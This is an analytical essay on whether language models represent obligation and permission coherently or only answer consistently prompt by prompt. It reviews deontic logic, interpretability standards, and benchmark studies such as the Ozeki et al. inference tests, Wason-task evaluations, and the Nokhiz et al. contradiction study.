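# Do language models hold a coherent internal model of duty and permission, or only answer consistently prompt by prompt?

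## Duty, permission and the two hypotheses

People often ask large language models for moral advice, and the models answer in terms of duty and permission. An act is obligatory if one must do it, permitted if one may do it, and forbidden if one must not do it. Philosophers call these statuses *deontic*. Current models use deontic words fluently, but it is less clear whether anything inside a model corresponds to them, such as a state that represents "forbidden" and shapes the answer however a user phrases the question.

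A user can question a model in at least five ways about a single act, such as reading a colleague's private email without asking. Suppose the model answers, to separate questions, that the act is not permitted, that it is forbidden, and that one must refrain from it. It also rates the act's acceptability as 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and when the user asks what to tell a friend who is about to do it, the model answers "tell her not to". These answers are consistent, and there are two quite different explanations for this.

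One explanation is that the model has a *stable normative model*: a single internal state represents the act's deontic status, and the answers to differently worded questions all depend on that state. The other is *local consistency*: the model has learned a separate way to answer for each answer format. The answer format is everything about a question except the case itself (the wording, the order of the options, their labels, the type of reply requested). The model has learned from one body of text what tends to follow "Is it permitted to...", and from another how advice to friends usually goes. Under this explanation, if the five answers agree, it is because the texts the model learned from agreed.

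| Question about reading the email | Stable normative model | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permitted? | No | Probably no, the usual reply to such questions |
| Is it forbidden? | Yes, and always the opposite of the answer on permission | Yes or no; a general pull towards "no" would give "no" here too |
| Must one refrain? | Yes, and always the same as the answer on "forbidden" | Can shift with the word "must" |
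| Rate it from 0 to 10 | A low number, which rises if new facts make the act permitted | A number with habits of its own, which may stay put when the yes/no answers change |
| Advise a friend | Advice against, unless other considerations outweigh the verdict | Can follow the friend's apparent wishes |

The hypotheses in the two columns may predict identical answers on a familiar case like this one. Their predictions are more likely to differ when the facts change. If the colleague is in hospital and has asked for someone to check the inbox, a stable normative model should change all five answers together, while separate routes may change only some of them.

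Published results give some support to each side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models of the GPT-4.1 generation everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?* and asked for verdicts in three formats. In a sample of 1,200 dilemma versions, a model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be an artefact, because one format let the model reply freely and a second model then sorted the replies into five categories of blame, a task on which human annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time. But models gave the same verdict in the two fixed-label formats in only 67.6% of cases, far less often than one would expect given that they changed their verdicts just 4 to 13% of the time when asked the identical question again.

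*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that words like *must* and *ought to* distort models' judgments of obligation, though these are the words from which a model would most naturally learn what obligation is. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is sensible advice, but it doesn't state a duty. Yet GPT-4o gave everyday sentences containing such words an average obligation rating of 4.90 out of 5, higher than human raters did. Local consistency predicts that a model would go from the word "must" to the verdict "obligatory" with little attention to the act.

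On the other side, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million separate trials. The yes/no answers were often unreliable, shifting with the word "yes" or with the option that came first. But the models' numerical ratings and free-text decisions largely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.87. Huang argues that separate calls cannot coordinate, so agreement across so many formats must come from a stable underlying disposition. That seems right about the disposition, but the argument is weaker for a single internal state, since separate routes to an answer could agree without coordinating if they learned from the same texts.

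### Obligation, permission and the square

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies what follows from claims about duty, supplies an exact statement of how the answers ought to fit together. Write OA for "A is obligatory", PA for "A is permitted" and ¬ for "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), which its authors revised in November 2026, takes O as basic and defines the rest from it. An act is permitted when there is no duty to refrain from it (PA means ¬O¬A), and forbidden when there is such a duty (O¬A). Logicians traditionally arrange the main statuses in a square:

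| | |
|---|---|
| Obligatory: OA | Forbidden: O¬A |
| Permitted: PA | Omissible (one may leave it undone): ¬OA |

Each status in the upper row implies the one below it. Diagonally opposite statuses contradict each other, so exactly one of each pair is true. The upper two cannot both be true, and at least one of the lower two must be.

Three relations from this square matter most for testing a model, and Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give everyday sentences for each:

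- ¬OA is equivalent to P¬A. If it is not mandatory to shower every day, it is acceptable not to.
- ¬PA is equivalent to O¬A. If you are not permitted to litter, you must not litter.
- OA implies PA. If you must take care of your health, you may take care of it.

The two equivalences are hardly more than definitions. Put ¬A into the definition of permission and P¬A becomes ¬O¬¬A; the double negation cancels, which leaves ¬OA. The implication from duty to permission is different. Written out in terms of O, it says that if A is obligatory then ¬A is not, and this is the substantive principle that obligations never conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the definitions and the free exchange of logically equivalent statements, the whole square stands or falls with that principle. Someone who has promised one friend to keep a secret and another friend to tell it may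 well deny the principle, and would not be confused in doing so. A test that uses such dilemmas to catch a model in a contradiction may therefore catch only a respectable philosophical opinion. (Richer deontic logics run into well-known paradoxes as well.)

Applied to the email, the second equivalence makes "forbidden" and "must refrain" the same claim, and "permitted" its denial. Only two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three yes/no questions are coherent: yes to "permitted" and no to the other two, or no to "permitted" and yes to the other two. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would give a coherent pattern a quarter of the time. Logic does not determine the rating or the advice in this way. One can advise a friend against something permissible because it is unwise, so a mismatch there is weaker evidence of incoherence than a mismatch among the yes/no answers.

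An act is *optional* if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden (¬OA and ¬O¬A). Suppose you have borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon with as much charge in the battery as it had. Returning it fully charged is optional. Buying the friend dinner as well is *supererogatory*, meaning good beyond what duty requires, and therefore also optional. Optional acts are not always morally indifferent, since it matters morally whether people do things like buying the dinner. In logic, permitted acts include obligatory ones, but in conversation "you may" often suggests "you need not". A model that interprets "permitted" as "optional" will therefore appear to break the rule that duty implies permission.

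### The parts of a language model

Stating the hypotheses precisely also requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer. A model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ ... wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. To produce a reply, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. After the prompt "Is it permitted to read a colleague's private email? Answer yes or no", a model might give "No" a probability of 0.93 and "Yes" 0.06. These probabilities carry more information than the printed word, because a printed "No" looks the same whether its probability was 0.93 or 0.51.

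A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*. After each layer, it holds a long vector of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*. Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps: *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's hidden state after the last layer. On either hypothesis, this final state contains everything relevant to the answer, and it cannot be the same for all five email questions, since it has to produce "No" in one case and "1" in another. The hypotheses differ on what happens in the middle of the stack. If the network has a stable normative model, it works out the status of the act somewhere before the end, in a form that does not depend on the type of reply, and later layers turn this status into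 whatever the question asked for. On the local consistency hypothesis, there is no such common stage.

In a *black-box study*, researchers see only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including output probabilities. Huang's study is black-box because outsiders can use the Claude, GPT and Gemini models only as a service. To read hidden states, outside researchers need a model with published weights, and they usually work with fairly small ones. As a result, most of the evidence about the strongest models is behavioural, while most of the evidence about internal states comes from weaker models. A finding from one group of models may not hold for the other.

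The five questions should also be asked in five separate conversations. A standard model starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, but within a conversation its previous answers are part of its input. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to "think of an object" need not choose one. It can generate answers that fit those already given, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Five coherent answers about the email in one conversation could come about in the same way, even if the model had not reached a verdict when it gave the first.

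### A general scale, or several characters

A third possibility is that all five answers depend on a stable internal state, but one that records only how good or bad the act is. If that state marked reading the email as bad, the model would answer that the act is not permitted, rate it low and advise against it. These answers would not reveal that the model has no notion of duty.

Returning a borrowed car is good, and returning it and buying the owner dinner is better, so any rule that makes an act obligatory when it is good enough will make the dinner a duty if it makes the return one. But keeping the car is forbidden, while skipping dinner is not. A model could repair the rule by scoring omissions as well as acts and treating anything below a cut-off as forbidden, but it would then have the deontic structure it seemed to lack. Supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, are therefore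 valuable test cases, and a test made up only of crimes and kindnesses cannot show whether a model distinguishes duty from goodness.

There is evidence that models have something like a general scale of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate sentences separately for morality and grammar. The two ratings were nearly uncorrelated in humans (0.05), but their correlation was 0.46 in the open model Qwen2.5 7B. It rated the grammatically flawless sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" -3.77 for grammar on a scale from -10 to 10. The grammar ratings became more accurate when the researchers intervened on the direction in the hidden states that tracks moral value, so the interference was internal and not just a habit of phrasing. However, immoral content lowered the grammar ratings while bad grammar hardly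 affected the morality ratings, which fits a strong moral signal influencing other judgments better than it fits a single scale of goodness.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the models' internals. In 14 open models, the attention heads that shift a verdict on a theft have the same effect for a rude remark or a risky shortcut. When the prompt omits the word "morally", they have as much effect for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. The models can still tell the standards apart. When asked what a case is a matter of, they favoured the human annotators' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time. This strongly supports shared evaluative machinery, but it leaves open whether the models represent duty and permission, because each test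 pair contrasts a better version with a worse one, and a simple scale from better to worse would capture that difference.

Another possibility is that a language model holds many normative models, one for each character it can simulate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it makes more sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, much as we do to a person in a novel, than to the network. Each character could be coherent on its own. The model would condemn reading the email in all five formats when prompted to play a strict compliance officer, but might defend it in all five when prompted to play a tabloid reporter.

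Here, a model is coherent if its values stay steady, even when its conduct varies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona. Researchers can also measure traces of characters inside models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from a list of 275 roles, including editor and jester, and computed directions for such characters in the internal states of three open models.

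Changing the format of a question can also change the character the model adopts. A yes/no question may bring out something like an examiner, and a plea for advice something like an indulgent friend. Two coherent characters would then produce answers that look consistent only prompt by prompt. A fair test has to vary the format while holding the character fixed, then vary the character while holding the format fixed.

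### When an internal state counts as a belief about a norm

If someone found a state in the middle layers that differs between forbidden and permitted acts, it would have to meet further requirements to count as the model's view of what is forbidden or permitted. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose such requirements for factual beliefs, which they treat as states that mark a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. Their four standards are *accuracy*, *coherence*, *uniformity* and *use*, and they treat each as a matter of degree.

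Coherence requires that readings from the model's state be logically consistent, stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and extend to logical combinations of sentences. This carries over to norms with little trouble, because the square specifies which readings must match and which must be opposite. We can check this without knowing whether reading the email really is wrong. But coherence is a weak test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can behave as consistently as "this is true". With norms, the alternatives are even more similar, because what the law or an employer forbids can obey the same square as what morality forbids.

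They use "uniformity" to mean that the same decoding method works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. For norms, the equivalent would be one method that works for private email, medical consent and broken promises, which is close to the stable normative model hypothesis. They are guarded about whether uniformity holds for facts, citing work in which the direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. If truth lacks a single location in a model, forbiddenness may lack one too, and a model could then track norms piecemeal, without one internal representation of them.

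The standard of use requires the model to use the state as a belief, which researchers can test by altering the state and observing the output. For factual beliefs, it is hard to say how the output should change, since a liar and an honest speaker both benefit from knowing the truth but behave quite differently. For norms, changing "forbidden" to "permitted" should reverse three yes/no answers and raise a rating. The effect on the advice to the friend is harder to predict, because a model may register that an act is forbidden and help with it anyway.

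Accuracy is the difficult criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein require that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions whose answers the model should know and the investigators do know. They therefore rule out most of philosophy and anything else in serious dispute as test material, which excludes much of ethics. They regret this, because disputed questions are the ones on which one would most like to know what a model thinks.

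A prior question is whether norms can be accurate at all. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the logician David Makinson's view that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or false". The usual reply separates a norm from a report of one. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for an hour" is granting permission, while a passer-by who says the same thing is describing the local rules and can be wrong. So an investigator can write an answer key for "Does company policy permit staff to read each other's email?", but a high score would show only that the model can report the policy accurately, not that it has reached a verdict of its own.

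The other option is to use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. But acts that everyone condemns tend to be harmful, illegal and shocking all at once, so a state that tracked any one of these properties would pass the test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with truth. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier to read true and false from hidden states, and it scored over 80% on common facts. Their sentences contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. For the same reason, normative test sets need forbidden acts that do no damage (a snooper finds nothing and tells no one), permitted acts that hurt someone (taking a job that a friend wanted), and supererogatory acts.

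Perhaps the best substitute for an answer key is the model's own *stance*, meaning its judgment of a case after subtracting the effect of the answer format. We would then test whether the internal state predicts the model's own conclusion, right or wrong. This loses some of the purpose of testing for accuracy, since Herrmann and Levinstein wanted true beliefs to help explain why models succeed at their tasks. It also assumes that the model has a stance, which it may not if the local-consistency hypothesis is true.

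### Good values and consciousness

Using the stance in this way separates the question of whether a language model has a coherent normative model from the question of whether it gives good moral advice. A language model could have a stable normative model on which reading other people's email is always permitted. It would pass every test of coherence and still be a bad adviser. One whose answers come from separate routes might usually give excellent advice. Moral competence requires more than stability. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a paper in *Nature* by its researcher May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and other universities argues that current tests don't prove moral competence, which takes more than plausible-sounding advice. May and colleagues want evidence of how and why a model responds to a moral scenario as it does. An internal state that carried deontic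 status would supply part of the "how", but it would leave open whether the model had the right reasons.

Whether a language model has an internal model of duty and permission is a separate question from whether it is conscious. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", a system that would list an AI system's attitudes, such as its beliefs, from the facts about its algorithm. It treats logging conscious states as a possible extension with its own difficulties. A state that marks an act as forbidden belongs on the list of attitudes. It could govern a model's answers whether or not the model is conscious, just as a thermostat's setting governs the heating whether or not the thermostat is conscious.

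## Testing the logic of obligation and permission through prompts

An investigator can begin by checking whether a model's answers respect the deontic square. Suppose she asks whether an act is obligatory, whether it is permitted and whether it is forbidden, each in a separate conversation, and records the probability of "yes" each time. If the model gives some probability to other replies, such as "It depends", she divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The numbers in this table are invented.

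| Act | Obligatory | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted + forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a borrowed car on time | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Buying the owner dinner as well | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Reading a colleague's private email | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

If every obligatory act is permitted, then P(obligatory) ≤ P(permitted). Every act is either permitted or forbidden, but not both, so P(permitted) + P(forbidden) = 1. The answers about the car break both rules, the first by 0.91 − 0.74 = 0.17 and the second by 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. The answers about the email break only the second rule, by 0.11, and those about the dinner are off by a negligible 0.01. Probabilities that obey the rules also give the probability that an act is optional, which for the dinner is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.90.

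A general bias towards answering "yes" would raise both "permitted" and "forbidden" and push their sum above 1, so it may fully explain the 1.11 for the email. The same bias would raise "obligatory" and "permitted" together and largely cancel out when we compare them, so it is less likely to explain the gap of 0.17 for the car.

Passing the test proves little, since a model that gave 0.5 to every question would satisfy both rules exactly. There is a similar dispute about probability judgments. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills checked, among other things, whether GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite were consistent, and argued that GPT-5 appears to have a consistent internal model of probability. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites their work, but its own results, on inferences with the word "probably", go against that conclusion.

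### Eleven patterns of inference

In 2025, Ozeki and colleagues tested the same logical links differently, by giving models a premise and a conclusion and asking whether the conclusion follows. This measures whether a model recognises the rules, which is slightly different from whether its own verdicts obey them. A model could do badly on this test and still never call an act both obligatory and forbidden.

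The test has 11 patterns of inference. Five are valid, three are invalid (for example, "You are not required to use the internet, so you are not allowed to use it"), and three involve "or" and are controversial. From these patterns the researchers made 640 normative problems. They also made 480 *epistemic* problems, which are about knowledge, by replacing "obligatory" with "certain" and "permitted" with "possible" in the eight patterns without "or". They tried three types of prompt: the problem alone (zero-shot), the problem after one solved example of each pattern (few-shot), and the problem with a request to reason step by step (chain of thought).

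| Accuracy (%) | Normative: zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Epistemic: zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 97.0 | 85.3 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 94.1 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 86.8 | 67.3 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 88.3 |

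When given only the problem, every model did worse on norms than on knowledge, GPT-4o by 9.5 percentage points. But only the normative set contains the controversial "or" patterns. On the eight patterns that the two sets share, GPT-4o averaged 90.6% for norms and 93.8% for knowledge, a gap of only 3.2 points.

GPT-4o scored 97.0% in the few-shot condition, but the prompt included a solved example of the same pattern, so the score is less impressive than it looks. Ozeki and colleagues suspect the model was matching superficial features. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference overall and sometimes lowered accuracy. On the inference from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", which is practically a definition, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.7% to 31.7%.

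The content of the problems mattered too, although it should be irrelevant to whether an inference is valid. Some statements agreed with common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), some contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used made-up verbs such as "flibbertigibbet". GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the congruent problems, 72.3% on the incongruent ones and 87.3% on the nonsense. All five models did best on congruent content. (The study lists Phi-4 as an exception, but its results pattern by pattern give Phi-4 88.0% on congruent and 75.9% on incongruent problems, so the summary table seems to have the two figures the wrong way round.)

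Part of GPT-4o's drop comes from an uneven mix of problems, since one of the controversial patterns has no congruent version. On the eight uncontroversial patterns, its accuracy fell from 96% on congruent problems to 86% on incongruent ones. Most of that fall comes from the pattern "not permitted, so obligatory not to", where GPT-4o got all the congruent problems right but only 45% of the incongruent ones. It seems to have judged whether the conclusion was plausible instead of whether it followed. People make the same mistake, but it's the kind we would expect from a model that is only locally consistent.

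### "You must, so you may"

The most striking failure was in inferring permission from duty. GPT-4o accepted "obligatory, so permitted" in only 56.7% of problems, yet it accepted "not permitted, so not obligatory" in all of them. The second inference is the *contrapositive* of the first, meaning that it swaps the premise and conclusion and negates both. The two are logically equivalent because both rule out an act that is obligatory but not permitted. GPT-4o mini showed a similar gap (38% against 82%), as did Llama 3.1 8B (38% against 87%).

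GPT-4o's step-by-step answers suggest that its errors may come from the wording of the problems rather than from faulty logic. The problems expressed permission in several ways, including "You can choose to". Told that "You must take care of your health", GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows, because "can choose to" makes it optional. Most English speakers would agree. This phrase probably doesn't account for every error. If the five wordings that the study lists were equally common, it would affect a fifth of the problems, and GPT-4o failed on 43%. But "you may" and "you are allowed to" also suggest, more weakly, that the action is optional.

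This explanation requires GPT-4o to have changed its reading of "permitted" between the two questions. If it had read the word as "optional" both times, it should have rejected the contrapositive as well, since an act that is not optional may be obligatory. People change their reading too, usually dropping the suggestion that an act is optional when the sentence is negated. "You may leave" suggests that you are free to stay, but "you may not leave" simply forbids leaving, and nobody takes it to mean that leaving is either forbidden or compulsory.

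The epistemic problems support this explanation. In these, GPT-4o accepted "certain, so possible" 91.7% of the time but the contrapositive, "not possible, so not certain", only 75% of the time. This is probably because "not certain" suggests in conversation that the thing may still be true. A failure of logic would probably not shift from one form of the inference to the other when the vocabulary changes. In both sets of problems the errors occur where the wording misleads, so they are weak evidence against a stable normative model.

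GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave newer open models 200 problems in ten patterns. They did not retest "obligatory, so permitted", but they included "You may take the train, so you may also not take the train", which tests whether a model reads "may" as "optional". Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, accepted such inferences 16% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary models that answered directly. Reasoning models thus mostly take "may" in the logician's sense, and would presumably have less trouble inferring "may" from "must".

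*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how models apply rules, using 6,232 legal and policy tasks. The best model tested scored 44.4% on the hardest numerical cases. Long statutes and calculations could cause such errors even in a model that handles duty and permission perfectly, so the low score is weak evidence about whether models follow the square.

### Ross's paradox and free choice permission

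The controversial inference patterns with "or" need separate treatment, because a model can depart from standard deontic logic on them without being incoherent. In that logic, an act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could go without breaking a norm, and permitted if it happens in at least one.

*Ross's paradox*, which the philosopher Alf Ross described in 1941, concerns the inference from OA to O(A or B). If you post the letter in every acceptable world, then in every acceptable world you post it or burn it. So "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it". This sounds wrong to most people because it suggests that burning the letter would satisfy the obligation.

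*Free choice permission* is the opposite case, an inference that people accept but that is invalid in standard deontic logic. From "You may have cake or fruit", people infer "You may have cake". This doesn't follow in the logic because the premise is true if you have cake or fruit in at least one acceptable world, and that could be a world with fruit and no cake.

Logicians cannot simply add free choice to the textbook system. That system already allows the step from "You may have cake" to "You may have cake or burn the house down", since a world with cake in it makes the longer statement true. Free choice would then allow the step to "You may burn the house down", so permission to do one thing would imply permission to do anything. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that logicians must restrict the principle or abandon it. The paper develops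 a restricted version, which allows the step from "cake or fruit" to "cake" only if having cake is not independently forbidden.

A model that rejects Ross's inference and accepts free choice therefore agrees with ordinary speakers, while one that does the reverse agrees with textbook deontic logic. An investigator would have to look at combinations of answers to find real incoherence. For example, a model would contradict itself if it accepted both steps of the argument about the cake but denied that you may burn the house down.

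In 2025, Ozeki and colleagues counted the everyday answer as correct. By that standard, GPT-4o got Ross's inference wrong in 60% of problems when it was given no examples. In the later study, reasoning models gave the everyday answer to 12.5% of the Ross problems and 36.3% of the free choice problems, while ordinary models reasoning step by step gave it to 50% and 80%. One of the ordinary models, a Qwen model, rejected the inference from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to an obligation to recycle it or incinerate it at home, partly because burning plastic is unhealthy.

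But the answers depended heavily on what the prompt asked for. For all the problems on which logic and everyday judgment diverge, Ozeki and colleagues subtracted the share of everyday answers from the share of textbook answers, giving a score from −1 (always everyday) to 1 (always textbook). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.75 with a neutral prompt, −0.01 when the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, and 0.97 when it asked for strict formal logic. Much of the disagreement is apparently about what "follows" means, and is weak evidence about how the models represent duty. The answers counted as everyday come from the literature in logic and linguistics, and nobody has yet checked the individual problems against the judgments of a large sample of speakers.

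### How much the word "must" decides

Pragmatics also makes it harder to interpret the finding that obligation words inflate judgments of duty. *Deontological Keyword Bias* tested several models on sets of 445 sentences, with and without words such as "must" and "should". Adding such a word to everyday sentences raised the share GPT-4o labelled deontic from 2% to 98%.

The prompt, however, asked whether the *sentence* was deontic. A linguist could reasonably call the umbrella advice deontic because it tells someone what to do, without believing that anyone has a duty to carry an umbrella. The effect remained when the prompt asked whether the sentence expressed an obligation. When it asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models' answers still depended on the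 keyword.

GPT-4o labelled only 6% of the sentences about real duties as deontic when they contained no obligation word. People gave such sentences an average obligation rating of 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-4o gave them 0.30. One example describes a father of two who updates his children's emergency contacts at school. People can infer the duty from his role, but GPT-4o apparently didn't. Its response is partly defensible because the sentence only reports what the father does.

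*Deontological Keyword Bias* also tests something closer to a judgment about what someone has to do. In 110 scenarios, a person has an obligation but cannot fulfil it, and the model must decide whether compliance is still mandatory. Obligation words made little difference to these decisions. Models also classified sentences better when given two positive and two negative examples and told to explain their reasoning. With this prompt, six models labelled an average of 28% of everyday sentences with obligation words as deontic, down from 88%, while their scores on real duties stayed at 95%. The keyword effect is large, but it seems to affect how models classify sentences more than what they conclude about a case.

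### Finding the rule-breaker

Another way to test a model's grasp of duty is to ask what would violate one. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known task of this kind in 1966. In one version, the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and four cards show "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". Each card describes one situation, with whether blood was spilled on one side and whether the nurse wore gloves on the other. To find out whether anyone has broken the rule, you need to turn over "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards when the rule is about numbers and letters, but many more do when it is about a duty.

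In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 160 such problems, half with deontic rules and half with descriptive ones. Like people, every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 41 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3 32B solved 98.8% of the deontic problems and 60% of the descriptive ones, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% and 12.5%.

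Familiar content, rather than a special mechanism for reasoning about norms, could produce much of the models' advantage on deontic rules. The deontic rules are about guards, lawyers and visitors doing recognisable things, while the descriptive rules pair things like prime numbers and lowercase letters at random. A fairer comparison would include descriptive rules about people, such as "If it rains, the guard takes the bus".

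The errors also suggest that the models took a shortcut. They tended to choose cards that matched the words of the rule and to overlook "not", a habit psychologists call *matching bias*. When a rule applied only if a car was *not* in front of the building, Gemma 3 27B picked the card that said the car was there. The shortcut happens to give the right answer for prohibitions. If the visitor must not enter, "visitor entering" is both the card that matches the rule and the one that could show a violation. The model gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could show a violation 95% of the time for prohibitions of this form, but only 55% of the time for the corresponding obligations.

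Abe and colleagues left out permissions because nothing can violate a rule like "If the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter", so the right response is to turn over no cards. That seems a missed opportunity for our question, since turning any over would reveal that a model was treating "may" as "must".

### Contradictions in free answers

All these tests restrict the model to a label or a choice of cards. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, let models answer freely and then looked for contradictions. They used four dilemmas, including one about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each dilemma they wrote three prompts based on duty, three on utility and three on virtue. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which includes deontic logic, and the researchers compared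 every pair of answers within each group of three. They report contradiction rates of up to 78%.

That figure is 7 of 9 pairs, for the dementia case with duty-based prompts. The study's tables add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%. Ten of the 19 come from Llama 3.1 8B. That model and the other two tested, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss-20b, are all small by current standards. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts only once, so there is no way to tell how many contradictions would have appeared if the researchers had repeated the same prompt.

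The prompts are also a problem because they use the same question about opposite acts. One is worded as an accusation that the reader violated a universal duty by lying to the mother, another as an accusation that the reader was rigid in telling her the truth, and both end with "Is this morally correct?" Someone who firmly believed that the lie was right should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

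The translation step worries me most in principle, and the study's own worked examples show why. In one answer about the mother, Llama wrote that the correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that correctness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on long-term consequences. The translation turns "depends on" into "if and only if", which gives (writing M for "the choice is correct"):

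- M if and only if B, where B says that motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision
- M if and only if O(W and E), where W says that one weighs honesty against protection and E that one considers the long term

It follows that B is equivalent to O(W and E). The researchers count this as a conflict because the two statements differ in meaning, but statements with different meanings can both be true. If M, B and O(W and E) all hold, both formulas are satisfied, so the two answers are vague and differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other.

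In another example, Llama called it "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" to share library funds with smaller branches, and the translation turned this into an obligation. That obligation clashed with another answer, which said that favouring busy branches could also be justifiable. If both policies are merely permitted, the clash disappears. So the translation confused permission with obligation, and a test of deontic coherence depends on that distinction. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation can lose nuance and that they covered few scenarios, but these examples suggest that even the 18% is too high.

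### A checklist for apparent contradictions

Before concluding that a model's views on duty and permission are incoherent, an investigator should ask four questions.

- Does the failure depend on a "not"? Ozeki and colleagues also tested arguments with two premises, and found that models did worse when the second premise and the conclusion contained negations. It helps to ask about "forbidden" as well as "not permitted", and to run the same pattern with "certain" and "possible". A model that fails there too probably has trouble with negation in general.
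- Would a careful speaker have given the same answer? "It would not be wrong to" expresses permission with less suggestion of a free choice than "you can choose to". People should answer the same questions, since a pattern that they share is poor evidence of a defect peculiar to models.
- Does the result change with the act? Each pattern needs the same acts, including some that offend common sense, or a difference between patterns may be a difference in content.
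- Would someone else translate the answer in the same way? Two people should translate each free answer without seeing the answer they will compare it with, and a program should check that the formulas really cannot all be true. They also need to look beyond words like "should". Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, found that AI-generated text uses "should" and "have to" less than contemporary human writing does, so a translator who relied on such words could miss duties that a model had expressed in other ways.

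## Separating a model's judgment from the format of the question

A model can have a settled view of an act and still look incoherent, because the format of a question can bias its answer. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate runs into serious trouble. Either answer to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" is reasonable, but if you answer "no", you should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?" *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models often answer "no" to both.

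Researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. Later experiments reworded the dilemmas and added everyday conflicts modelled on *Am I the Asshole?* Reversing the question in the everyday conflicts made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media.

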